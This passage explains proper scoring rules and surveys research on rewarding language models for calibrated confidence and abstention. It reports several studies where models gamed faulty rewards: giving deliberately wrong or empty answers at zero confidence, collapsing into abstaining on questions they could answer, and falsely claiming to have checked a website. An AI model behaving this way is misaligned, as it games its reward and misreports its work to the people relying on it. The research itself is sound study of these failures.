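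For simplicity, the penalty could be the error itself, with no square or logarithm. The table shows the expected penalty under each of the three rules for a forecaster who believes the probability is 70 per cent.

| Report | Squared error | Logarithmic penalty | Plain error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.30 | Infinite | 0.30 |

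If the penalty is the plain error, a forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely does best to report 100%. Each percentage point he adds lowers the penalty by 0.01 with probability 0.7 and raises it by 0.01 with probability 0.3, so adding another always lowers the expected penalty. If the penalty is the squared error, each further point lowers it by less when the event happens and raises it by more when it doesn't. The expected decrease and increase balance exactly at 70%, his true belief.

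### A picture of every proper rule

There are infinitely many proper scoring rules, and the same kind of graph can represent all of them. The horizontal axis shows the expert's belief that the event will happen, from 0 to 1, and the vertical axis shows his expected pay. Each report earns one amount if the event doesn't happen, plotted at the left edge, and another if it does, plotted at the right edge. A straight line joins the two points, and its height at any belief is the expected pay from that report for an expert who holds that belief.

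A scoring rule is therefore a collection of straight lines, one for each report, and the expert picks the report whose line is highest at his own belief. The highest parts of the lines form a convex curve, which sags in the middle. The rule is proper if the line for each report touches this curve directly above that report.

Suppose a rule gives a reward of 1 minus the squared error. Plotted against the system's belief, the expected reward for an honest report is a curve that falls from 1 at both edges to 0.75 in the middle. The expected reward for reporting 70 per cent is a straight line from 0.51 to 0.91, which touches the curve at 0.79 when the belief is 0.7. The line for reporting 100 per cent runs from 0 to 1, so at the same belief it is only at 0.70. The honest report's expected reward is therefore 0.09 higher, which is the difference between the expected penalties of 0.30 and 0.21.

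The construction also works in reverse, so any convex curve gives a proper rule. At each point on the curve, a straight line touches it from below, and the line's heights at the two edges of the graph are the payments. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) credits this correspondence to Savage (1971), who proved it for events with finitely many outcomes. Gneiting and Raftery (2007) extended it to general probability spaces, which include quantities such as tomorrow's temperature.

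### Constant pay is the flat curve

If the curve is a horizontal line, every report shares that line and the expert's pay is constant, just as his pay minus his costs is constant under equal markups. Constant pay is proper but not strictly proper, because a misreport earns as much as the truth. A sloped straight line is also proper but not strictly proper, because the expert's pay then depends on what happens but not on what he reports. This is similar to k(s) in the last section, the grader's general generosity with one kind of contract.

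A strictly proper rule needs a curve with no straight stretches, because any two reports on the same stretch pay the same. Whoever pays the expert also has to find out whether the event occurred, because that determines whether the payment is 0.91 or 0.51.

A constant payment can also be combined with a scoring rule. Suppose an expert receives 1 minus one-hundredth of his squared error. If he believes the probability is 70 per cent, he earns 0.0009 more on average by reporting 70 per cent than by reporting 100. This difference breaks the tie in favour of honesty, even if he feels no guilt about cheating. But it is too small to restrain a mechanic who gets 0.20 worth of pleasure from replacing coolers.

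The trainer also doesn't need to learn the truth every time. If a lawyer carefully reads one contract in a hundred, picked at random, and the trainer applies the quadratic rule only to those, the average incentive is the same as applying the rule to every contract at one-hundredth strength.

In theory, a strictly proper rule favours an honest report at any positive strength, but in training the strength matters. With a penalty weight β of 0.05 for leaving the reference model, the exponential formula multiplies the odds of "70 per cent" against "100 per cent" by about 6 if the quadratic rule applies at full strength, but by only 1.02 at one-hundredth of that strength.

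Stray markups also distort reports less under a strict rule than under the garage's price list, where a difference of one cent changed every repair. Suppose the grader likes confidence and adds a bonus of 0.1 times the stated probability to the full quadratic rule. Someone who believes 70 per cent then does best by reporting 75 per cent, which is off by only 0.05, half the bonus rate.

An error in what the trainer treats as the truth does more damage. The hurried grader in the last section accepted "fine" for 70 per cent of flawed contracts. Suppose the trainer scores the system's stated confidence against her verdicts. A system that has answered "fine" about a contract it knows to be flawed then does best to report 70 per cent confidence in that answer. The rule still elicits an honest forecast of the grader's verdict, but not of whether the contract is flawed.

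### "I don't know" as a point of indifference

People often want an answer from an AI system and not a probability, but they may prefer no answer to a doubtful one. A trainer can choose how sure the system should be before it answers. Let a right answer earn 1, "I don't know" earn 0, and a wrong answer cost t/(1 − t), where *t* is the chosen threshold. A system with confidence *p* in its best answer can then expect to earn

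p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

by answering. This is positive when *p* is above *t* and negative when it is below. At *p* = *t* it is zero, so the system is indifferent between answering and abstaining.

With *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer scores −3. The expected score from answering is 0.2 at 80 per cent confidence, −0.2 at 70 per cent, and zero at 75 per cent. On the graph, "I don't know" is a horizontal line at zero. The line for answering rises from −3 at zero confidence to 1 at full confidence, and crosses the horizontal line at 0.75.

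Equal markups produce a tie for every car, but here the tie occurs at only one level of confidence. If the trainer sets the threshold at the point where an answer is just barely worth having, it doesn't matter how the system breaks the tie.

A threshold reveals only whether the system's confidence is above or below it, but averaging over many thresholds reveals more. Suppose the system states a confidence *p* with each answer, and the trainer then draws a threshold *t* at random between 0 and 1. If *p* is below *t*, the trainer treats the answer as "I don't know" and gives a reward of *t*. Otherwise a right answer gets 1 and a wrong one gets 0, so the system faces the same threshold as before. Averaged over thresholds, a right answer gets 1 − (1 − p)²/2 and a wrong one gets 1/2 − p²/2. Apart from a constant and a factor of one half, this is a reward for being right minus the Brier penalty.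 *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same combination. Each threshold bends the curve sharply at a different place, and together the bends form a smooth curve, so the reward for the stated confidence is strictly proper.

### Why right-or-wrong grading makes guessing pay

Most tests of language models don't penalize wrong answers, which amounts to a threshold of zero. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that this helps explain why models hallucinate, or confidently state plausible falsehoods.

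They argue that hallucination starts before any reward training. A model that learns from a large body of text can pick up spelling and grammar because these follow patterns, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday that way. They show that if 20 per cent of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the model should be expected to get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong at this stage. Later training could teach it to say "I don't know" instead, and their second argument is about why it often hasn't.

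If a right answer earns 1 while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0, any guess that might be right scores better on average than abstaining. For example, a random guess at someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so it earns about 0.003 on average. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore one that has the same knowledge but admits what it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten influential tests graded answers only as right or wrong. The tenth gave partial credit for expressing uncertainty, though possibly less than for a fair answer containing a falsehood.

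They propose telling the model in the question how the test will score mistakes, as some examinations do. India's engineering entrance examination and earlier versions of the American SAT took off marks for wrong answers and told candidates so. (Their preprint gives the penalty for a threshold of 0.75 as 2. It should be 3, since a penalty of 2 makes guessing worthwhile above 67 per cent.)

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues tested the proposal on 4,326 short factual questions in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). They used four models that were then near the frontier, each with and without a simple, cautious method for reducing errors. In this method, the model answers twice, compares its answers and abstains if they disagree. The table shows average scores per question. "Penalty" means that a wrong answer loses 1 point, which makes the threshold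 50 per cent.

| Model | Accuracy: normal, cautious | Penalty, model not told: normal, cautious | Penalty, model told: normal, cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71, 0.61 | 0.43, 0.52 | 0.46, 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49, 0.42 | 0.05, 0.28 | 0.18, 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49, 0.36 | 0.02, 0.21 | 0.22, 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37, 0.34 | 0.07, 0.14 | 0.14, 0.17 |

The cautious method lowers every model's score when only accuracy counts, so a developer who wanted a higher ranking would leave it out. Adding a penalty to the scoring reverses this, and every model scores better with the method than without it.

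Claude's scores illustrate the argument particularly well. Subtracting its penalised score from its accuracy shows that it answered about 30 per cent of the questions wrongly, so it must have declined about a third. GPT-5 got about 44 per cent wrong and declined few. GPT-5 is well ahead on accuracy, but Claude is slightly ahead once mistakes cost a point. When the researchers told the models to make their best guess every time, Claude's accuracy rose from 0.37 to 0.46. (They warn that they used default settings and didn't design the test to compare models with one another.)

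### Objections to the argument

Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea in both examinations and hallucination research. The table suggests that much of the penalty's effect doesn't depend on telling the models about it, since the cautious method scored higher whether or not they knew. Telling them did help the models that weren't using the cautious method. Grok 4's score rose from 0.02 to 0.22, so it evidently changed which questions it answered.

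A model can change which questions it answers without following the threshold, a distinction that *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) draws in its title. Kalai and colleagues also tried penalties of 3 and 9. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but without the cautious method all four had negative average scores at both levels, so they would have scored higher by answering "I don't know" to everything. A stated rule makes it worthwhile for a model to act on its confidence, but that doesn't help much if its confidence is too high.

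Another objection is that a test score isn't a reward. Developers don't train models directly on league table rankings, and they can penalise mistakes in training however the public tests are scored. Kalai and colleagues reply that developers use these scores to choose their data, model designs and algorithms, so the scores still shape the models. That seems likely, but the experiment shows only that a penalty would make one cautious method look good. It doesn't test whether developers would respond by releasing models that hallucinate less. Direct rewards for abstaining do seem to work. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance.

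OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, states that no model will always be right, because some questions have no answer that anyone could find. Greater accuracy alone therefore will not eliminate hallucinations, but a model can still avoid them by abstaining.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge limits that are harder to overcome. People rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question, so even a model that follows stated thresholds perfectly would have to guess which threshold a user wants. The right threshold also depends on the harm a mistake could do, which is small for a misremembered acronym and large for the capacity of a lift. Three possible marks are also too few to grade ordinary speech, since "Some time in autumn" may be a better reply to a question about a birthday than either a precise date or "I don't know".

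### Paying for research

A proper scoring rule rewards an expert for reporting what he believes, but he may not have done much to inform that belief. Proper rules differ greatly in how much they reward him for finding out more.

Liu and Saona give the example of an analyst who thinks a project is as likely to succeed as to fail. Research would move his estimate of success to either 75 or 25 per cent, with equal chance. Suppose all payments must lie between 0 and 1. Under constant pay, he gains nothing from the research, just as the mechanic gains nothing from the inspection. If he earns 1 minus his squared error, the research raises his expected pay from 0.75 to 0.8125, a gain of 0.0625. If he earns 1 when the outcome he called more likely happens and 0 otherwise, it raises his expected pay from 0.50 to 0.75, a gain of 0.25. If the research costs him 0.10, he will do it only under the last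 rule.

The difference arises because research is worth more to him the further the curve on the graph climbs on either side of his starting belief. The last rule has a V-shaped curve with its point at 50 per cent, where he is indifferent between the two predictions and has the most to gain from finding out which is better. Liu and Saona report that Li and colleagues (2025) proved that a V with its point at the starting belief gives the strongest incentive when payments are bounded and the expert doesn't mind risk.

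But a V is made of two straight lines, so reports of 60, 75 and 90 per cent all earn the same. The V therefore motivates research best but gives the analyst no reason to report exactly how confident he is afterwards. Mixing the two rules avoids most of this problem. Nine parts of the V to one part of the quadratic rule gives a gain of 0.23 from research and makes the honest report strictly best.

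A threshold for abstaining raises a similar difficulty. Suppose a system should abstain unless it is at least 75 per cent confident. If it is 50 per cent confident and more work could raise that to 70 per cent at most, the work does not improve its score, because it should abstain either way.

The best rule also depends on what the person paying wants to know. Neyman (2024) devotes a chapter of *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* to rules that reward precise forecasts and compares the common ones with the best possible on an "incentivization index". Liu and Saona report that when the unknown is a continuous quantity and the aim is to make the expert's information as precise as possible, the best rule pays the whole budget if the estimate is close enough and nothing if it isn't.

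Choosing the best rule can also require knowing what research costs the expert, which the person paying usually doesn't know. Chen and colleagues designed an algorithm that announces a new rule each round and learns from how the expert responds, so that the average loss from using the wrong rule shrinks over time. *Provably Efficient Algorithm for Best Scoring Rule Identification* (Wang, Li and Wang, 2025) presents a faster algorithm. Getting twice as close to the best rule takes about four times as many rounds with this algorithm, compared with eight times as many with the earlier one. Both algorithms assume that the person paying can see which research method the expert chose, but not what the expert found.

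### Experts who dislike risk

A strictly proper rule makes the expert's income uncertain, and he may misstate his belief to reduce that uncertainty. Liu and Saona illustrate this with a quadratic rule that pays up to 100. An analyst who believes a project has a 75 per cent chance of success, and says so, gets 93.75 if it succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, or 81.25 on average. If he reports 50 per cent, he gets 75 either way, which a sufficiently cautious analyst will prefer.

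Less cautious people shade their reports less. If an analyst values money by its square root, so that 100 is worth only twice as much to him as 25, his best report is about 69 per cent. Anyone who took that figure as his actual belief would underestimate the project's chances, even though the rule is strictly proper for people who care only about average pay.

If the person paying knows how the analyst values money, she can adjust the payments. This analyst values money by its square root, so she would pay him the square of the score, which restores the original rule. If she doesn't know, she can pay in lottery tickets, so that a score of 93.75 gives him a 93.75 per cent chance of winning a fixed prize. Because he can only win the prize or not, he wants the best overall chance of winning, however much he dislikes risk, and an honest report gives him that chance.

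Without a lottery, very few scoring rules are proper at every degree of risk aversion. Liu and Saona work out which rules are for a yes-or-no event, assuming one standard family of preferences. Setting aside reports of complete certainty, they find only two kinds. In the first, the payment doesn't depend on the report, as with constant pay. The second pays a fixed amount if the outcome the expert called more likely happens and a smaller fixed amount if it doesn't. So a payer who knows nothing about an expert's attitude to risk, and can't use a lottery, can find out which outcome the expert thinks more likely but not how sure the expert is.

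Risk aversion is less of a worry in training AI systems. If training maximises average reward, two answers with the same average reward count equally, however much their rewards vary. The objective therefore gives a system no reason to move a report of 75 per cent towards 50.

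## Have scoring-rule rewards made language models report their confidence honestly?

Unlike a weather forecaster, a language model that answers a question and then states its confidence chooses what its forecast is about. Rewarding it only for accurate confidence can therefore favour a wrong answer. Suppose a model is 70 per cent sure that the capital of Australia is Canberra, and its only reward is a penalty equal to the squared error of its stated confidence. If it answers "Canberra" and reports 70 per cent, its expected penalty is 0.21. If it answers "Paris", which is certain to be wrong, and reports 0 per cent, its penalty is zero.

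Models rewarded only for a low squared error in their stated confidence have learned to give wrong answers. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, took a model that answered 63 per cent of their test questions correctly and trained it further on the squared error alone. It learned to give empty or trivial answers with 0 per cent confidence, so it was perfectly calibrated but got nothing right. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, trained a smaller model in the same way on four sets of questions, and it got at most 3 answers in 10,000 right.

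### Adding a reward for being right

Damani and colleagues repair the reward by adding 1 for a right answer. Let *p* be the chance that the answer is right and *r* the stated confidence. The expected squared error is p(1 − p) + (r − p)², as in the last section, so the expected reward is

p − p(1 − p) − (r − p)² = p² − (r − p)².

For any answer, honestly reporting confidence, *r* = *p*, maximizes the expected reward, which is then p². Since p² grows with *p*, the best answer is the one most likely to be right. The table shows the expected reward for honest reporting on three answers to the question about Australia.

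| Answer | Chance of being right | Squared error only | With 1 added for a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 70% | −0.21 | 0.49 |
| Sydney | 30% | −0.21 | 0.09 |
| Paris | 0% | 0 | 0 |

The reward for being right has to be large enough that the model prefers its best answer to a nonsense one. If the squared error counts double, the expected reward for honest reporting is *p* − 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is negative whenever *p* is below one half. A model whose best answer has a 40 per cent chance of being right would then expect −0.08 for giving it and 0 for giving a nonsense answer. With the logarithmic penalty at normal strength, the nonsense answer has the higher expected reward when *p* is below about 65 per cent. A larger reward for being right lowers that threshold but never removes it, because the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit. The trainer can avoid this problem by limiting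 how close to 0 or 100 per cent a stated confidence may go.

A proper rule passes Tan and colleagues' test if a right answer with zero confidence earns at least as much as a wrong answer with zero confidence. The repaired reward only just passes, because both answers earn 0. Tan and colleagues also prove that every reward that passes is a mixture of the abstention thresholds from the last section, plus fixed amounts that are at least as high for right answers as for wrong ones.

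### When models give up

Tan and colleagues tried several such rewards on the three-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, an open model from Alibaba. The questions came from HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several paragraphs. Some of the paragraphs were missing, so many questions were hard to answer. The table shows the share of right answers after training.

| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
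|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus squared error | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the squared error | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness minus logarithmic penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

Doubling the penalty reduced the model's right answers by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones. This is what one would expect from a model that gives up on questions it is unlikely to get right. Some of its replies were "Unknown", with a confidence of 0.

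The harm a faulty reward does depends on the questions. On one set of mathematics problems, where the model got only about half of the easy ones right, both faulty rewards reduced accuracy to practically zero. On another set, where it got 95 per cent of the easy ones right, doubling the penalty made almost no difference.

Damani and colleagues had earlier found the logarithmic version fairly harmless when they trained a larger model on HotpotQA, where accuracy was 59.5 per cent, compared with 62.1 per cent for the squared error. But the same version failed in a guessing game with five options and very little information, where the model's best guess was usually poor and it abstained on nearly every round. A developer who tested only on HotpotQA might well have concluded that the reward was safe.

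### What the repaired reward achieved

In their main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained the seven-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. They removed one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer two thirds of the questions, so that the model would often have good reason to doubt its answer. They compared the repaired reward with an ordinary correctness reward, and with a classifier trained to predict whether the answers of the model trained on the correctness reward were right.

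The results use two measures of confidence. The *calibration error* is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of right answers, with answers grouped by stated confidence. If a model's stated confidence is always 90 per cent and 60 per cent of its answers are right, the error is 0.30. The *ranking score*, or AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. In each cell below, the first figure is for HotpotQA and the second is the average for six tests on which the model had not trained.

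| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of this kind | 39.7%, 53.3% | 0.53, 0.40 | 0.54, 0.54 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0%, 53.9% | 0.37, 0.46 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| Correctness reward, with classifier | 63.0%, 53.9% | 0.07, 0.24 | 0.66, 0.58 |
| Correctness minus squared error | 62.1%, 56.2% | 0.03, 0.21 | 0.69, 0.68 |

The correctness reward produced a model that reported at least 90 per cent confidence in almost every answer. Adding the squared error to the reward removed nearly all of the calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. Instructions alone were much less effective, reducing the error only from 0.37 to 0.34 when the researchers asked the overconfident model to think through its doubts before stating a confidence. In training on mathematics, the same change to the reward reduced calibration error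 from 0.26 to 0.10, while accuracy fell from 72.9 to 72.7 per cent.

The average for the unfamiliar tests hides large differences. The next table gives the calibration error on each test after training on HotpotQA. The last two columns are for the model trained with the repaired reward.

| Test | Error, correctness reward | Error, repaired reward | Accuracy | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
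| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 0.38 | 0.06 | 60.8% | 0.73 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 0.88 | 0.34 | 12.1% | 0.60 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 0.09 | 0.30 | 91.3% | 0.73 |
| GPQA (expert-written science questions) | 0.60 | 0.16 | 41.5% | 0.55 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 0.61 | 0.19 | 45.4% | 0.72 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 86.3% | 0.74 |

Compared with the ordinary reward, the repaired reward did worst on CommonsenseQA, the easiest test. Damani and colleagues explain that the overconfident model looks well calibrated there only because it is nearly always sure and nearly always right. That is fair, but it doesn't account for the calibration error of 0.30 in the model trained with the repaired reward. If the gaps between confidence and accuracy all ran in the same direction within each test, that model claimed about 61 per cent confidence on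 CommonsenseQA, where it was right 91 per cent of the time, and about 46 per cent on SimpleQA, where it was right 12 per cent of the time. It had evidently learned to be less confident in general, but had only partly learned to recognise which kinds of question it was good at.

### Fixing the answer first

Another way to avoid the trap is to fix the answer before scoring the confidence. In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) had a model answer each question and then, in a separate step, state its confidence from 0 to 10. Training changed only the second step, so the model could gain nothing by answering badly. This let them use the logarithmic rule, with a limit on extreme reports, without adding a reward for correct answers.

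Training an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on TriviaQA cut its calibration error from 0.35 to 0.02 and raised its ranking score from 0.59 to 0.86, while accuracy stayed at 63 per cent. Training on questions with several right answers cut the error on such questions from 0.53 to 0.08. The method also helped four other models, though less evenly, with final errors between 0.03 and 0.15.

The model trained on TriviaQA was then tested on two unfamiliar datasets. Its error on medical examination questions fell from 0.45 before training to 0.11 after. On CommonsenseQA, this method too failed to reduce the error, which was 0.28 before training and 0.29 after, although the ranking score improved from 0.54 to 0.64.

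Damani and colleagues tried something similar with the squared error, starting from their overconfident model. The calibration error was a respectable 0.08, but the ranking score was only 0.53. They suspect that a model already trained for correctness is a poor starting point, which seems plausible because such a model rarely expresses doubt.

### What later studies found

The formula p² − (r − p)² describes the highest reward, but training may not reach it. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, found that the repaired reward noticeably lowered accuracy when they trained Qwen3-8B, a newer model, on mathematics. Their explanation is that in most models, confident answers are right more often than hesitant ones, so a training step that makes right answers more likely also tends to raise confidence. If the model is already overconfident, a training step that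 lowers its confidence tends to make right answers less likely.

Their method applies one reward to the words of the reasoning and answer, and another to the stated confidence. On average over five mathematics tests, it was as accurate as training for correctness alone and 4.3 per cent more accurate than training with the repaired reward. Calibration error fell from 0.435 before training to 0.128 after.

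A more stubborn problem is that training reinforces only what a model already does at least occasionally. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, examined three models before any confidence training and found that fewer than 5 per cent of their responses stated a confidence below 50 per cent. If a model says "30 per cent" once in a thousand answers, training can rarely reward it for doing so. Wang and colleagues prove that how often a model already states a given confidence limits how strongly training can push it towards or away from that confidence.

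Training Qwen3-8B with the repaired reward lowered the calibration error but didn't raise the ranking score. The model had shifted its confidence between a few high values until they matched its average accuracy. On a harder mathematics test its accuracy was 39.1 per cent lower than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7 per cent lower. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) also reports that confidence clusters on the same few values for right and wrong answers, under both the repaired reward and the method of Ma and colleagues.

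One exception is the older Qwen model that Damani and colleagues trained on HotpotQA, which used the whole range of confidence. But when they repeated the experiment with Qwen3-8B, the calibration error fell only from 0.36 to 0.23 and the ranking score rose only from 0.53 to 0.58. These results fit what Wang and colleagues describe.

Wang and colleagues propose a preparatory stage that trains the model on examples spread evenly across the range of confidence. Each example's target confidence is the average of the model's success rate on that question and the result of that particular attempt. They report that this stage improved both calibration and ranking for five training methods on 16 tests, while accuracy stayed about the same.

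The shape of the reward also matters. Tan and colleagues compared several rewards that all make honest reporting best but differ in how heavily they penalise overconfidence and underconfidence. Rewards that were lenient towards overconfidence mostly produced the more overconfident models, although in theory all the models should have ended up equally well calibrated.

*The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) finds a further problem with agents that use tools, such as a search engine. When the rewards for right and wrong attempts overlap, an agent's stated confidence can stop being informative. The paper proposes keeping a clear gap between the two, so that every right attempt earns more than any wrong one, whatever the stated confidence.

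### Rewards for saying "I don't know"

Rewarding abstention is simpler, since the model doesn't have to state a number. *TruthRL* (2025) compares two reward designs. When right answers earn 1 and everything else earns 0, training quickly removes almost all abstention. If wrong answers earn −1 instead, while abstentions still earn 0, the model still abstains on a meaningful share of questions.

Fixed rewards of this kind can also teach a model to stop attempting questions. Suppose that early in training a model responds to a question eight times, with six wrong answers and two abstentions. The average reward is −0.75, so the abstentions are 0.75 above average and the wrong answers 0.25 below it. Training then makes abstention more likely, even if the model could soon have learned to answer the question. *KARL* (2026) finds that groups of responses like this dominate what the model learns about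 abstaining, and that the resulting collapse into abstention can be irreversible. A model that no longer attempts a question never produces a right answer for training to reinforce.

*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) tries to prevent this in search agents by tying the reward for abstaining to the estimated chance of success. If the chance is *p*, abstaining earns roughly 1 − *p*, so the agent should answer when *p* is above one half. But abstaining on a hopeless question then earns almost as much as answering an easy one, which looks much like the original problem. The method subtracts a further penalty when the agent abstains too often. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* reports that moderate rewards for abstaining worked and that larger models lost the least accuracy.

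Training a model to abstain when it is unsure does little to calibrate the confidence it states. Damani and colleagues trained a model with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. When they then told it never to abstain and asked for its confidence, its calibration error was 0.31, not much better than the 0.37 of a model rewarded only for correct answers. The reward had taught the model to judge whether its chance of being right was above or below 50%, but not how far above or below.

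### Calibrated but not candid

A model can have zero calibration error while withholding nearly everything it knows about which of its answers are right. Suppose it answers 100 questions and knows which 60 answers are right and which 40 are wrong. If it reports 60 per cent confidence in all of them, it is perfectly calibrated, but nobody can tell which answers to trust. The squared error averages 0.24 for this uniform report and zero for the honest one, so the reward favours honesty. But most of these studies judge success by calibration error, which is zero for both reports.

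In the mathematics experiment by Damani and colleagues, the model trained with the repaired reward and the separate classifier had the same calibration error, 0.10, but the classifier had a higher ranking score, 0.78 compared with 0.67. The classifier, which read similar solutions, therefore separated right answers from wrong ones better than the model's stated confidence did. This doesn't prove that the model left information out of its stated confidence, because the classifier had its own training and judged another model's answers. In the study by Bani-Harouni and colleagues, a classifier trained on the model's internal activity ranked the answers less well than the stated confidence did, with a score of 0.82 compared with 0.86.

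Both they and *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) argue that a model's internal activity already contains information about whether an answer is right, and that training teaches the model to put this information into words. If so, these rewards do bring reports closer to that information. But honesty depends on whether reports match the model's own belief, so a model that sincerely overrates its accuracy is honest even though it is badly calibrated. All the figures so far compare reports with the truth, not with the model's belief.

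The confidence reports can contradict one another, which is one sign that they aren't simply beliefs. Damani and colleagues asked their model the same question several times and added up its confidence in mutually exclusive answers. On HotpotQA the total was usually close to 100 per cent, as it should be, but on unfamiliar tests it was often higher.

The reward also covers only the answer and the stated confidence. One of the questions in the paper is who won an oceanography prize in 2018. The overconfident model gave a wrong name with 100 per cent confidence, while the model trained with the repaired reward gave another wrong name with 25 per cent, which is a real improvement. But in explaining its doubts, the second model stated that the awarding society's website had no information about the winner, although it was answering from memory and hadn't looked.

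One version of the model was first trained on examples of careful doubt and then on mathematics. On unfamiliar tests it had the lowest calibration error of all the models in that experiment, 0.18. But it often worked out the right answer in its reasoning and then gave an apparently random number as its final answer. These final answers misreported what it had worked out, yet its low confidence in them was well calibrated. Damani and colleagues attribute the misreporting to a habit from mathematics, since adding one sentence of instruction raised accuracy from 43.8 to 49.8 per cent.

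### Questions without an answer key

All of these rewards need a person or program to decide whether an answer is right. Damani and colleagues kept only mathematics problems with numerical answers because marking errors could make training unstable. Bani-Harouni and colleagues also used only answers that a fixed rule could check. They suggest that another language model could act as judge, but then the stated confidence would become a forecast of the judge's verdict, with the faults described in the last section. Tan and colleagues also warn that marking errors can affect the confidence a model learns to state.

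A developer might instead train on questions with known answers and hope that the habit of honest reporting carries over to other questions. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* offers some encouraging evidence. It describes a model that trained only on mathematics and then took SimpleQA, the test of obscure facts. The model got very few answers right, but its calibration rivalled that of much stronger models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. It also did well on measures that don't depend on accuracy, which matters because a model that gets nearly everything wrong can be well calibrated just by doubting every answer. The paper concludes that calibration is a skill separate from knowledge.

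SimpleQA has an answer key, however, and so do all the other tests in these experiments, so they show what happens when the subject changes but not when nobody can check the answer. The difference may matter, because questions whose answers graders can't check are likely to be harder and less like a quiz than those in the training set. The closest test is probably GPQA, whose science questions are hard even for educated people outside the field. On GPQA, the repaired reward cut the calibration error from 0.60 to 0.16, but the model's confidence was barely better than chance at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, with a ranking score of 0.55.

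## Can a reward stay neutral when the answer changes what happens next?

Scoring rules suit weather forecasting because a forecast of rain doesn't make it rain. Most research on scoring rules makes a similar assumption. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) quotes an explicit version from 1956, in which neither the forecaster nor the person paying him can influence the event. The assumption fails if somebody uses the forecast to decide what to do, or if the forecast itself makes the event more or less likely. In either case, a rule that is proper for weather forecasts can reward a misreport.

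### Advice that decides what gets tried

Suppose a manager can launch one of two products. Product A has a 60 per cent chance of success and product B has 10 per cent. Only her adviser knows these figures. She asks him for both, launches the product with the higher forecast, and charges him the squared error of his forecast for that product. Nobody learns how the other product would have done.

If he is honest, she launches A and his expected penalty is 0.24. If he instead forecasts 5 per cent for A and the true 10 per cent for B, she launches B and his expected penalty is 0.09. He is never penalised for the false forecast because she never tests A. B's markup is 0.15 higher than A's because its failure is easier to predict. The language model that answered "Paris" to be sure of being wrong exploited the same gap. The manager would also struggle to catch her adviser, since every forecast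 she can check is honest and, over many launches, well calibrated.

Othman and Sandholm described this problem formally in 2010. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) retells their example, which uses the logarithmic penalty and two options with success chances of 50 and 25 per cent. The adviser reports 20 per cent for the better option, which steers the decision maker to the other one and cuts the adviser's expected penalty from 0.69 to 0.56. Othman and Sandholm proved that no symmetric scoring rule prevents this if the decision maker always takes the option that looks best. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so it rewards a correct forecast of failure as much as a correct forecast of success.

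The gap can be much larger than 0.15. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a best action with several equally likely outcomes and a bad action whose poor result is certain. With ten outcomes and a quadratic score that gives 1 for a perfect forecast, an honest adviser scores 0.1 on the best action and 1 on the bad one.

### Choosing at random

The manager could stop always launching the better-looking product. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2011), in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, trace the problem to the fact that she can check only the forecast for the option she chose. The remedy is to give every option some chance and to weight the scores accordingly. Suppose she launches the better-looking product nine times in ten and the other one time in ten. She then divides the adviser's penalty by the probability with which she picked the product she launched. If he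 is honest, his expected penalty is

0.9 × (0.24/0.9) + 0.1 × (0.09/0.1) = 0.33.

The probabilities cancel, so he gains nothing by changing them. If he lowers his forecast for A to 5 per cent, B becomes the likely launch, but his expected penalty rises to 0.63 because his error on A now counts in full.

This lowers her chance of a success from 60 to 55 per cent, because she sometimes launches a product she knows to be poor. She could launch B only one time in a thousand, but she would have to multiply the penalty by a thousand when she did. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, by the same group, finds that she can't avoid the loss entirely, because a strict incentive to be honest about every action requires giving every action some chance of being chosen.

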